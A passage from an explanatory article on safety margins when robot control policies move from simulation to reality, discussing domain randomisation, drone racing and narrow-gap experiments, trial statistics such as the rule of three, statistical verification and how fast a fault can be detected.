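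As and colleagues chose λ partly through tests on the robots themselves. They first scaled it to a range where the penalty was about as large as the ordinary cost, then started with the largest value in that range and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the budget. The claim of zero-shot safety rests on the first and most cautious of these deployments. Each later reduction in λ gave up margin for reward. Once a policy's real cost just meets the budget, the constraint is active again, and the policy has little margin if its motors wear.

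### Errors that all the simulators share

The penalty depends only on differences between the simulators' predictions. Suppose the warehouse robot's simulators are noiseless and vary its steering, but all have the same brakes and the same dry floor. When the robot drives straight at the dock edge, every simulator predicts the same stopping place, so the penalty is zero for any λ. On the wet floor, the robot still stops 15 centimetres past the edge.

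In a noisy simulator, v also includes ordinary randomness, because each prediction is a random draw. This happens in SPiDR's counterexample, where the simulators are identical but v is about ¼ for both actions. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a λ of 3.96 makes the policy always choose a₂, which is safe. With λ = 2, it chooses a₁ about half the time and exceeds the real budget. Above 3.96, even a₂ appears to exceed the budget, so no policy is permitted. The right value is 4γε/(1 − γ), so the designer would have to know the size of the shared error in advance.

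The simulated tests suggest that the penalty often helps with shared errors anyway. As and colleagues varied only the motors when training on a navigation task, then tested the policies with up to 5% more mass and as little as 60% of the damping. For the pole task, they again varied the motor in training, then also changed the pole's length in testing. SPiDR met its constraint on all six simulated tasks, while plain randomisation met it on none. This is probably because states that are highly sensitive to the motor's strength, such as a nearly upright pole, are also sensitive to mass and length, though this is not guaranteed to hold for every error. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes the randomisation in SPiDR's navigation task as very limited and uses much wider ranges.

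The theorem also covers only shifts in the transition dynamics. It assumes that the costs and starting states are the same in simulation and reality, and that the policy observes the true state. It therefore doesn't cover a dock edge in a new place or a lagging position sensor. In one test, As and colleagues gave the policy camera images instead of the true state. The policy still met its constraint, but they had changed the dynamics and not the camera.

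*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), co-written by some of SPiDR's developers, uses SPiDR to train cautious initial policies and then lets them improve through further learning. The policies violated no constraints in its simulated tests. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the individual policy in its actual environment. Before each new policy takes any action, they test it on data that the currently deployed policy has collected in that environment.

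## How much of the margin survived on real machines?

SPiDR's trials on a race car and a quadruped compared plain domain randomisation with randomisation plus a penalty, so they don't show how much margin the randomisation itself created. Measuring that requires changing the amount of randomisation while keeping everything else the same. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) did this with racing drones at Delft University of Technology in *One Net to Rule Them All*.

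### Four amounts of randomisation

The track was a figure of eight with seven square gates, each 1.5 metres wide. The researchers flew two drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. The larger drone has almost twice as much thrust for its weight. For each drone, they estimated the simulator's parameters, such as thrust, drag and motor speed, from manual flights. They trained one policy on those values and three more on simulators in which every parameter varied at random by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. The policies earned reward for progress towards the next gate and lost 10 points for a crash. Missing a gate ended the run.

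Each policy then flew the real track three times, for 12 seconds per flight, with no further training. The researchers repeated every flight in the simulator from the same starting point.

| Drone and randomisation | Gates, simulated | Gates, real | Mean speed, simulated (m/s) | Mean speed, real (m/s) | Crash rate in 1,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch, 0% | 46 | 5–7 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 0.6% |
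| 3-inch, 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 0.3% |
| 3-inch, 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 0% |
| 3-inch, 30% | 41 | 37 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 0% |
| 5-inch, 0% | 59–60 | 8–13 | 11.3 | 7.3 | 2.0% |
| 5-inch, 10% | 58 | 46–47 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 1.5% |
| 5-inch, 20% | 58 | 48–49 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 0.3% |
| 5-inch, 30% | 48 | 41–42 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0.1% |

The policies without randomisation were the fastest in simulation and failed in all six real flights. The 3-inch drone passed 5 to 7 gates, which takes less than two seconds in the simulator. With 10% randomisation, it passed 38 or 39.

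Crash rates in simulation gave little warning of this. On the 3-inch drone, the policy that failed had crashed in 0.6% of simulated runs, and the policy that flew best had crashed in 0.3%.

In simulation, 10% randomisation lowered the average reward only slightly, by 1% on the 3-inch drone and 7% on the 5-inch drone. At 30%, the reward fell by about a quarter on both. In real flight, both drones' rewards were highest at 10% randomisation and 10% to 13% lower at 30%, though the 5-inch drone passed slightly more gates at 20%.

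None of these flights needed more than 10% randomisation, but conditions changed only mildly. The battery, for example, was full for the first flight and almost empty by the third, which never lowered the gate count of a randomised policy by more than one. A damaged propeller or a strong wind might have exposed a difference between 10% and 30% randomisation.

Ferede and colleagues trained only one policy for each setting, so a difference of two or three gates between settings may be due to luck in training. Luck is much less likely to explain the failures at 0%, which occurred on both drones.

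### The same policy on a different drone

The researchers also tested each policy in the other drone's simulator, where the tuned policies crashed in 99.8% to 100% of runs and passed between one and four gates on average. Even 30% randomisation was too narrow to cover both drones. The thrust parameter is 14.3 on the 3-inch drone and 27.1 on the 5-inch drone, so training covered values up to 18.6 for the 3-inch drone and down to 19.0 for the 5-inch drone.

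A ninth policy was trained on ranges wide enough to include both drones, and it flew both successfully. It passed 31 gates on the 3-inch drone, about a fifth fewer than the best tuned policy, and 46 on the 5-inch, close to the tuned results. In simulation, its crash rates were 5.4% on the 3-inch drone and 1.2% on the 5-inch. On the 3-inch drone, it crashed far more often in simulation than the tuned policy that failed in reality.

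Chen and Hu's theory suggests that memory should help such a policy, because a policy with memory could work out which drone it was flying. Ferede and colleagues tried adding past actions, past states, or even the drone's true parameters to the network's input, but none of these clearly improved the reward. Ferede and colleagues suspect that the networks needed longer training or better tuning, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from memory.

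### Which boundary the drones reached

The drones that failed probably weren't flying too close to the gate edges. In a simplified model, the 5-inch drone's fastest possible lap takes 1.07 seconds, or 1.53 seconds if it must pass through the centre of every gate. The fastest trained policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality. Ferede and colleagues attribute most of the difference from the optimum to paths that stayed well away from the edges. A drone this size has roughly half a metre to spare on each side when it flies through the middle of a gate.

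The boundary may instead lie in the motors' limits or in the stability of the control loop. The network directly commands the four motors, and a policy trained on a single model can depend on exactly how each motor responds in that model. A small error in the model could then make the policy's corrections too strong or too late, as in Doyle's system. Ferede and colleagues do not establish which limit the drones reached.

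*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a bicycle-robot policy trained without any randomisation or noise. In simulation, it survived about as often as the randomised policy and rode slightly more slowly, at 2.6 metres per second. On the real bicycle, strong vibrations made it fall immediately. The vibrations suggest an unstable control loop, and the policy's lower speed in simulation makes excess speed an unlikely cause.

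The Delft team also hit a limit that its simulator did not model. In early high-speed tests, propeller vibrations pushed the accelerometer past its maximum reading of 16 g. The team solved this by mounting the flight controller on soft gel pads. Randomising thrust or drag in simulation would not have prepared the policy for a saturated sensor.

If the gate edges were not the active limit, the drones had unused margin there. Ferede and colleagues suggest changing the reward so that future policies fly closer to the edges. This would make them faster, but a slightly misplaced gate or an error in the position reading would matter much more.

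### Racing against an opponent

Margin can also come from other agents in the training environment. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compared two policies for 32-gram drones, trained in the same simulator with the same randomisation. One trained alone and was rewarded for progress towards the next gate, while the other trained against an opponent and was rewarded most for passing gates and finishing laps first.

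According to the comparison, neither policy collided with anything in simulation, although the table of solo runs lists one collision for the policy trained alone, in 50 runs on the harder of two tracks. Both had collisions on real drones, but the competitive policy had fewer. Its average speed also changed less between simulation and reality, by 0.43 metres per second compared with 0.76 for the policy trained alone. These results come from three races of three laps on each track.

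Pasumarti and colleagues believe that the opponent acted as a form of adversarial randomisation, because it kept putting the policy into difficult situations. They did not test this explanation. The two policies also had different rewards, so the opponent may not be the only reason for the better transfer.

The extra margin, whatever produced it, was not enough against every opponent. The competitive policy crashed in all three real races against a third policy, which had trained with a different reward and flew poorly on real hardware. In two of those races, it had a clear lead when it crashed. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the crashes to opponent behaviour that the competitive policy had not encountered in training. The drone and the track were the same as in its other races, so the shift was entirely in its surroundings.

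An opponent can also change how much margin a policy leaves. On the harder track, the competitive policy averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent but 5.3 after the opponent had crashed. Its speed at the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4 metres per second. After the crash, the policy would earn the rewards for leading at any speed, and flying faster would only add risk. A test flight without an opponent would therefore overestimate the margin in a real race.

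### Gaps slightly larger than the drone

The failure boundary has a known position when a drone flies through a narrow gap. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone 38 centimetres wide and 10 tall that had to fly through a tilted rectangular opening of 60 by 20 centimetres, using a camera and its own motion sensors. A perfectly centred and aligned drone has 5 centimetres to spare above and below.

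The drone succeeded in 29 of 30 flights through gaps tilted sideways by up to 60 degrees, and in 27 of 30 at steeper tilts, a difference that could easily be chance. A separate policy for gaps that leaned forwards or backwards succeeded in all 15 flights at 30 degrees, 12 of 15 at 45 degrees and 11 of 15 at 60 degrees. In most of its failures, the top of the drone hit the frame. Wu and colleagues blame the lack of a direct speed measurement, combined with moments when the gap left the camera's view.

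Training mainly rewarded the drone for getting through the gap without contact, and a wider clearance earned nothing extra. Part of the margin came from the simulator's collision model, which made the drone 11 centimetres tall instead of 10. More came from randomisation, in which the simulator pushed the drone with random forces and made it respond to commands more strongly or weakly than it should.

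When Wu and colleagues removed either disturbance from the training of the camera-based policy, its success rate dropped significantly at tilts of 60 and 80 degrees. The same change had little effect on a policy that received the exact position and speed. Randomisation was therefore most useful when the policy had to estimate its own state.

To test smaller clearances without wrecking drones, the researchers flew a real drone in a room with no physical gap. A motion-capture system tracked it, and a computer generated the images its camera would have captured. The recorded path showed whether the drone would have hit the frame. They tested each combination of gap size and tilt in six flights.

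The camera-based policy did about as well as the policy with exact information when the drone had 6.5 centimetres to spare above and below. At 3.5 centimetres, it fell clearly behind on the two steeper tilts. At 2 centimetres, both policies rarely succeeded. These flights come closer than the other drone trials to measuring how much margin a policy needs. This drone needed a few centimetres, and more if it had to rely on its camera.

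Flying faster reduces the same margin. Wu and colleagues trained policies with soft speed limits of 3, 4 and 5 metres per second, and one without a limit, which reached about 6.5. In simulation, the policies with exact information stayed reliable at every speed, but the camera-based ones got worse as speed rose, and real-world performance also declined. A faster drone receives fewer images per metre and has less time to correct an error, so the researchers chose 4 metres per second as a compromise.

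At the steepest tilts, the drone also reached its rotation rate limit. To roll far enough for a vertical gap, the policy commanded the maximum permitted 6 radians per second, so during that part of the manoeuvre it could not correct a late start by rolling faster.

### Several gaps in a row

On one of the tracks with three gaps close together, a policy with exact information failed in simulation at 0.8% of first gaps, 2.9% of the second gaps it reached and 5.0% of the third gaps it reached. The gaps differed in position and tilt, so the later ones may have been harder. But the drone also had to start each new manoeuvre from wherever the previous one had left it.

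Some policies that could complete a track in simulation hit the second or third frame on the real drone. Wu and colleagues suggest that small deviations build up from gap to gap and leave less room for recovery. But in their recordings of the failed flights, the drone's state after the first gap was still close to the simulated one, which weakens this explanation.

They offer two other possible explanations. The network's memory of earlier images may have drifted from what it would have been in simulation, even though the drone was in nearly the right place. Or the exit from one gap may leave so few safe paths through the next that a slight weakness in the policy is enough to cause a collision. The flights do not show which of these causes was responsible.

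### A swinging gap

When a gap moves, the drone's margin also depends on when it arrives. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a drone of the same width and height to cross an 80 by 25 centimetre opening that swings like a pendulum. When centred and aligned, the drone has 7.5 centimetres of clearance above and below.

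| Test | Successful flights | Number of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 99.3% | 1,000 |
| More accurate simulator | 81% | 100 |
| Real drone | 80% | 10 |

Almost all of the decline appeared in the second simulator, which the researchers had not used to train or choose the policy. Such a test can therefore reveal a lack of margin before anyone risks a real drone. The close agreement between 81% and 80% is partly luck, because ten flights are compatible with a true success rate from 49% to 94%. Bianco and colleagues excluded two more flights that appeared successful in the drone's logs, because no external video confirmed them.

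Both failed flights hit the bottom edge. The researchers estimated that the drone overlapped the frame by 4.6 centimetres in one and 9.3 in the other. If it was aligned with the gap, its centre was about 12 and 17 centimetres too low. In the training simulator, its average distance from the centre of the gap was 2.3 centimetres.

Bianco and colleagues suspect that the simulator misrepresented the drone's dynamics or how accurately it follows commands. They can't rule out perception errors or an effect of the starting position. One of the two failed flights started much higher than the successful ones, but the other started from a similar position.

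The thrust randomisation may also have left the policy vulnerable to constant errors. The simulator changed the thrust by up to 10% at random at every step, 60 times a second, so the errors largely cancelled out. Over half a second, these errors, if uncorrected, would typically move a hovering drone up or down by about 1.5 centimetres. A constant 10% loss of thrust, for example from a miscalibrated motor, would lower it by 12 centimetres in the same time. The policy can't correct such an error by sight just before the crossing, because the gap has left the camera's view.

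Wu and colleagues instead kept each random change in response for 30 to 90 decisions, so their policy had to cope with lasting errors, which resemble bias in a sensor rather than noise. It is unknown whether this would have prevented the two collisions. A designer has to choose how long a random error lasts as well as how large it is.

### Training on a gap that stands still

Both teams also tested policies trained only on stationary gaps. In simulation, Bianco and colleagues' camera-based policy crossed the swinging gap in 6.6% of runs, compared with 99.3% after training on moving gaps. A version with exact information crossed it in 31.5%.

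Wu and colleagues' policy did better with a different kind of motion. It flew a real drone through frames that someone moved or rotated by hand during the approach. In simulation, it kept up with much faster gaps than a policy trained without randomisation. Neither team tested the other's gap, so the two results don't conflict, but they make it hard to predict whether a policy will tolerate motion it has not encountered before.

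The timing of a change can matter as much as its size. In one simulated test, Wu and colleagues moved the gap sideways at 1 metre per second and stopped it suddenly at different distances from the drone. At 2 metres, the drone had enough time to adjust. At 1 metre, it hit the frame. At half a metre, it was already aligned well enough to pass.

### Success counts and clearance

Only the drone trials with narrow gaps measured the distance between the drone and the boundary. Wu and colleagues recorded where the drone crossed the plane of the gap, and Bianco and colleagues estimated the overlap in their two failures. The Delft team counted gates and measured speed, while Pasumarti and colleagues measured speed, collisions and wins. The bicycle study recorded, over 79 runs, how far the robot rode before it fell, which measures how long the margin lasted but not how wide it was.

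Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) reported only success counts in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*. Their 56-gram drone avoids obstacles with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of ordinary images. They trained its policy in a simple simulator that draws only moving edges. In a more realistic simulator, the policy reached its goal in 25 of 30 runs among plain surfaces and 21 of 30 among textured ones. On the real drone, it succeeded in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights on three increasingly difficult courses.

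The policy's input changed greatly between training and real flight. About 15% of the pixels in a typical training image were active, compared with 66% in a recording from a real flight. The policy still succeeded in 14 of 17 flights. The researchers had also rounded the network's numbers to fit it on a small chip. In the textured simulation, the rounded version succeeded in 19 of 30 runs, compared with 21 for the unrounded version. That difference is too small to show whether rounding reduced the success rate.

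Ou and colleagues included clearance in the training reward. The reward subtracts points as the machine comes within 80 centimetres of an obstacle and returns them as it moves away, so a close pass has almost no effect on the total unless it ends in a crash. This can guide early learning, but it does little to make the final policy keep a wide margin.

Small trials would be far more informative if researchers recorded clearance as well as successes, because a success count alone can't be used to predict how a fault would change the failure rate. Suppose a drone has 7.5 centimetres to spare above and below and succeeds in all 10 of its flights. That count is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. If the researchers also find that its vertical errors average zero with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, a Gaussian model puts the failure rate at about 1.2%. The same model predicts 6.7%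 if a later fault makes the drone fly 3 centimetres too low. However, ten flights would give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the tail might be heavier than Gaussian.

### A threshold in a tokamak

Outside robotics, Seo and colleagues varied the margin in the DIII-D fusion experiments by training policies with three different limits on tearability, the predicted likelihood of a tear in the plasma. They calculated tearability after each run with the same prediction model they had used for training, so their results don't measure the distance to a real tear. If that model were wrong about the plasma, the policy and the estimate of its margin would be wrong in the same way.

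The tearability scale is also hard to interpret. At the highest setting, tearability stayed around 0.7 for about two seconds or more without a disruptive tear. If 0.7 were the chance of a tear in each 25-millisecond prediction period, the plasma would almost certainly have torn within a fraction of a second. A threshold of 0.5 leaves more margin than 0.7 according to the model, but these numbers don't translate directly into failure rates.

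The most cautious policy could not lower the heating power further when an instability developed, although the model could predict it 300 milliseconds before the disruption. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes later DIII-D experiments in which a tearing predictor runs in 0.6 milliseconds and steers a mirror that aims the microwave heating, to suppress a tear before it starts. The mirror can still move when the beams are at their minimum power.

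## Can a shift be detected in time?

A tearing predictor protects a plasma only if its warning comes while the mirror still has time to move. Likewise, for any machine that runs close to a failure boundary, a person or program must detect a shift early enough to act on it. The safest time to detect one is before deployment, when failures happen only in simulation.

### Perturbation sweeps

In a perturbation sweep, engineers change one simulator parameter in steps until the policy fails. The warehouse robot approaches the dock edge at 2 metres per second and starts braking 1.1 metres before it. Engineers might lower its deceleration from 2 metres per second squared in steps of 0.1. The robot stops in time at 1.9 and goes over the edge at 1.8, so the boundary lies between those values. A sweep requires only the policy's actions, so a buyer can run one even if the supplier keeps the policy's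 inner workings secret.

Sweeping one parameter at a time can miss failures that occur only when two parameters change together. With braking at 1.9 and an accurate position reading, the robot still stops about 5 centimetres short of the edge. With normal brakes and a position reading that lags by 6 centimetres, it stops 4 centimetres short. With both faults, it stops 1 centimetre past the edge. Testing every combination soon takes many runs, because ten values for each of five parameters make 100,000 settings.

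*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies for three simulated robots across a range of settings, with 10,000 episodes per setting. An episode counted as a failure if the policy missed its goal or exceeded its safety budget. A policy passed if its failure rate was below 5%, with 90% confidence. One navigation policy passed without disturbance, failing in 2.9% of episodes. With 10% noise on its actions, it failed in 3.0% of episodes, but with the same noise on both actions and observations, it failed in 68%.

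That policy failed the test at every level of observation noise tried, from 5% up, so its limit lies between 0 and 5%. That is a wide range for anyone choosing a sensor. Five more tests, each halving the range, would narrow it to less than 0.2 percentage points.

Whether an evaluator detects a shift also depends on what they count as a failure. When GS and colleagues added 5% observation noise to a simulated car, the share of episodes in which it missed its goal rose from 0% to 70%, while the share in which it exceeded the safety budget fell from 20% to 15%. An evaluator who counted only safety violations would have recorded an improvement.

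They also delayed the actions of a more cautious car policy by up to five time steps and judged it unreliable under delay, though it tolerated some random variation in the car's dynamics. But this policy had narrowly missed the 5% standard even without a disturbance, so it had no margin by that measure.

### The rule of three

Few teams can afford 10,000 trials on a real machine, and a good policy may pass every trial they do run. Its failure rate may still be well above zero. If each trial fails independently with probability p, all n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

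p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives limits of 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Establishing a limit of 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The parking robot, with its best margin of 3.46 centimetres, goes over the edge on 0.027% of stops. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 11,000 stops without a fall. A robot with exactly that rate would get through that many without falling only one time in twenty, so a robot would need to be considerably safer than the standard to be likely to pass.

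The rule also assumes independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. Suppose a team runs 20 trials over four days, and the state of the floor decides every result on a given day. The team then has only four independent results, and the upper limit is 53% instead of 14%.

The limit also doesn't apply to conditions that the trials did not sample. If the floor is wet on one working day in twenty and the robot always fails on those days, its overall failure rate is at least 5%, no matter how many trials it has passed on dry floors.

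Simulated trials can make a small number of real ones more informative. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines the two while keeping a valid confidence interval for real performance. The interval applies to average performance over a fixed distribution of real environments, so it accounts for wet floors only if that distribution includes them.

### Statistical verification

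Curcio, Cao and Caccamo build such tests into training in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (August 2026). They choose a region of starting states and a distribution of disturbances, train a policy on a small set of scenarios, and test it on newly drawn ones. If the policy breaks a limit in any test, they add that scenario to the training set and resume training. If it passes every test, they enlarge the region and repeat.

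The final policy is guaranteed, with 99% confidence, to stay within all limits and meet its promised performance in at least 99% of scenarios from the final region. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, a fixed-size test needs 459 runs without a failure to support the same guarantee.

Retraining and retesting until a policy passes can weaken such a guarantee, unless the tester sets a stricter standard for each test. A policy just over the 1% limit has about a 1% chance of passing by luck. If the tester tries 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%.

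The verified region for a pole on a cart was 6 times as large as the region covered by a conventional mathematical proof, and the one for a quadrotor was 224 times as large. If these factors measure volume, they differ because a cart with a pole has four state variables and a quadrotor has twelve. Each verified region would then extend only about 57% further than the proof's region in an average direction.

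Four standard reinforcement learning policies failed the test for both the cart and the quadrotor, although all had trained on randomised simulators and their learning curves had levelled off. Even in the smaller regions, they broke limits in 2.6% to 14% of the cart scenarios and 5% to 48% of the quadrotor scenarios. Curcio and colleagues did not run these policies on the real machines, so their results don't show how well failing the test predicts failure in reality.

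In the drone manufacturer's detailed simulator, a linear controller with a mathematical certificate performed about as well as the two statistically verified policies. On the real drone, with a powerful fan blowing, it failed while the other two completed the course. Its certificate was based on a linear model that left out disturbances and modelling errors.

Statistical verification has a similar limitation. Policies from the first stage of training passed the test for the smaller regions, but one then failed to balance the pole, and neither of the two quadrotor policies completed its course in the manufacturer's simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for deployment. The failures also show that a policy can pass the test and still fail in a different simulator or outside the tested region.

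### Proofs and pilot programmes

In *At least it's an ethos?*, notes for a graduate seminar at Berkeley, Ben Recht (2026) argues that real robustness comes more from engineering expertise than from mathematical rigour. Most realistic decision problems are too hard to solve exactly, so engineers solve approximations and can't be sure what they have optimised. The linear-quadratic regulator can be solved exactly, but Doyle's example shows how fragile the solution can become when measurements are noisy. Engineers can add robustness to the problem itself, but that makes it harder to formulate and solve. Recht considers years of work in simulation and pilot programmes unavoidable.

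Drone racing supports him in part. The Delft team discovered only in real flights that vibrations could saturate its drone's accelerometer. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-guided racing drone whose software moved on to the next gate when the drone's estimated position crossed the plane of the current one. In one real flight, a small estimation error kept the estimated position from crossing that plane, and its team had to abort. They moved the threshold forward by 15 centimetres. They also had to cover part of the hall that the image software kept mistaking for a gate.

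But a pilot programme is also only a sample. After the change to the threshold, SkyDreamer completed all 15 of its flights on the small tracks. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a crash rate of up to 18% per flight, and this limit applies only to similar conditions. A pilot programme run in summer may never encounter the ice that causes a failure in winter.

Doyle's example also counts against part of Recht's conclusion, because it took mathematics to expose the fragility. A pilot programme would reveal it only if an actuator on one of its machines happened to differ enough from the model. Calculation is better suited to rare errors that a designer can specify, while pilot programmes are better for finding errors that nobody thought of.

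### Estimating the dynamics in flight

Some shifts begin only after deployment, so no earlier test can measure them. A policy may still infer them from how the machine responds. If a drone at full power climbs more slowly than usual, it may be carrying extra weight or its motors may have weakened. In either case, the policy can move away from the failure boundary by flying wider turns.

SkyDreamer's neural network keeps a running summary of the drone's camera images, rotation rates, motor speeds and past commands. During training, it also learns to estimate the simulated drone's true parameters, which vary randomly between runs, from that summary. The policy uses the same summary to choose its motor commands. In real flight the true parameters are unknown, but the network continues to estimate them.

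In simulation, the estimates settled within 50 to 100 steps (0.6 to 1.1 seconds), before the drone reached the first gate. The network accurately estimated the motors' maximum speed and the thrust they produced. It could not identify drag, which affects the measurements less directly. Some estimates also drifted over longer flights, which Verraest and colleagues attribute to training on shorter sequences.

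One real flight tested this ability with a draining battery. By the last of five laps, the motors' maximum speed had fallen from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second. Thrust grows with the square of motor speed, so the drone had lost more than half its maximum thrust. Training had covered maximum speeds only down to 2,480, and the simulated motors had never weakened during a run. SkyDreamer still tracked the decline, adjusted its path and completed all five laps.

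This was one flight, and no drone was flown without the estimates for comparison, so it doesn't show how much they helped. It was also a favourable case for detection, because the drone measures its motor speeds directly and the battery weakened over several laps. A propeller that breaks mid-turn would leave much less time.

In another case, on a larger track, five of six flights succeeded. The drone that crashed had its camera mounted at an angle that training had not covered, which Verraest and colleagues consider the likely cause. A calibration before the flight had measured the angle, so a simple rule against flying with any measured parameter outside its training range would have prevented the flight. If applied continuously, the same rule would also have stopped the successful battery flight before its end.

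The earlier Delft racing policy gained no clear benefit from extra inputs, which is evidence against the value of such estimates. Ferede and colleagues gave it at most three past actions or states, spaced up to 0.1 seconds apart. That 0.3-second window may have been too short, since SkyDreamer needed at least twice as long to settle on its estimates. But a short window can't explain why giving the policy the drone's true parameters didn't help either.

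The policy's ordinary input may have contained enough information. It included the drone's exact speed, orientation and propeller speeds, so the policy could correct many errors without identifying their cause. SkyDreamer had to work out its position and speed from camera images, so it had more use for memory. Neither experiment isolates the effect of this difference.

### Reaction distance and stopping distance

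A moving machine keeps travelling while its sensors and software respond. It can avoid an obstacle by braking only if

sensing range > v·t + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, it travels 1 metre before braking and 5 metres while braking. Its sensors must therefore see at least 6 metres ahead. If the deceleration halves, the braking distance doubles and the requirement rises to 11 metres.

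A machine that can sense only 6 metres ahead and hasn't detected that its brakes have weakened would hit the obstacle at about 7.1 metres per second. If it detects the fault earlier, it can lower its travelling speed to 7.2 metres per second and again stop within its sensing range. It could do so by braking briefly on a clear stretch. Braking for 0.2 seconds should reduce its speed by 2 metres per second, so a reduction of only 1 would show that the brakes had weakened.

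A fast drone travels far during even a short delay. SkyDreamer's simulator delays images by 33 milliseconds and actions by 11. At its top speed of 21 metres per second, the drone covers 92 centimetres in those 44 milliseconds. Identifying a change in the drone's dynamics takes longer. If a sudden fault took 0.6 seconds to identify, as the initial estimates did, a drone flying at 13 metres per second would first travel almost 8 metres, which is more than the 6-metre width of the area the small tracks typically occupied.

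A shield that blocks unsafe actions also has to intervene early enough. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) tests this on grids similar to lava world, with obstacles that appeared only after training. Without a shield, the agent followed its old route into an obstacle. A shield that stopped the agent just before the collision kept it safe but left it stuck. When the shield also simulated one step further ahead, the agent found a new route, on average about 6% longer than the shortest one.

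These agents can stop instantly, but a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second needs 1.1 seconds to react and stop. A shield that plans in steps of 0.1 seconds would therefore have to look 11 steps ahead, or 21 if the brakes weaken by half. Looking further ahead takes more computation and increases uncertainty about where moving obstacles will be. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their grid.

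The shield's safety model already contains the new obstacles, so it does not have to detect the shift. The shield also assumes that a safe fallback action exists. On a real machine, the time needed to detect the change adds to the reaction time.

### When the failure is the first sign

Suppose the warehouse robot's brakes now deliver 80% of the commanded force, and it can find this out only by braking. It normally commands a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared but can ask for more. How much more it needs depends on when it notices the fault:

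| Time after braking starts (s) | Distance left to the edge (cm) | Command needed to stop in time (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 65 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 8.0 |

Without a correction, the robot goes over the edge after 0.82 seconds. An extra 10 centimetres of margin would reduce the command needed at 0.75 seconds from 8.0 to 2.7. The margin gives the robot time to detect the fault, but it also needs spare braking force to stop. If 2 were already the maximum command, the robot would go over the edge no matter how quickly it detected the fault.

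An alarm that reacts sooner also produces more false alarms. Suppose the robot reads its speed 50 times a second with a random error of 0.05 metres per second, and that after a brake fault the gap between its expected and actual speed grows by 0.4 metres per second every second. An alarm set at three standard deviations would typically detect the fault after about 0.38 seconds, but with healthy brakes it would go off every 15 seconds of braking on average. At 4.5 standard deviations, false alarms would be more than an hour and a half apart, but detection would take 0.56 seconds and the required command would rise from 2.6 to 3.3. Averaging several readings would reduce this trade-off but not remove it.

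Some failures give no usable warning. On the route along the cliff, every slip is a fall, so an agent that has never met a slippery floor can only learn that this one is slippery by falling. An agent on the detour can slip without harm, so its distance from the boundary gives it information about the floor as well as time to respond.

The parking robot can get similar information from near misses. With a stopping error of 1 centimetre and a margin of 3.46 centimetres, it stops within 1.5 centimetres of the edge, or beyond it, on 2.5% of stops. If the edge moves 1 centimetre closer, this rises to 17%. Over 20 stops, an operator would then see three or four such events instead of the usual one or none, while the chance of a fall would be only 13%. The operator has to measure the clearance from the real edge, because a robot relying on an outdated map would record no change.

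The more precise robot, with its 0.41-centimetre margin, would almost certainly go over on its first stop after the same move, before the operator had seen any near misses.
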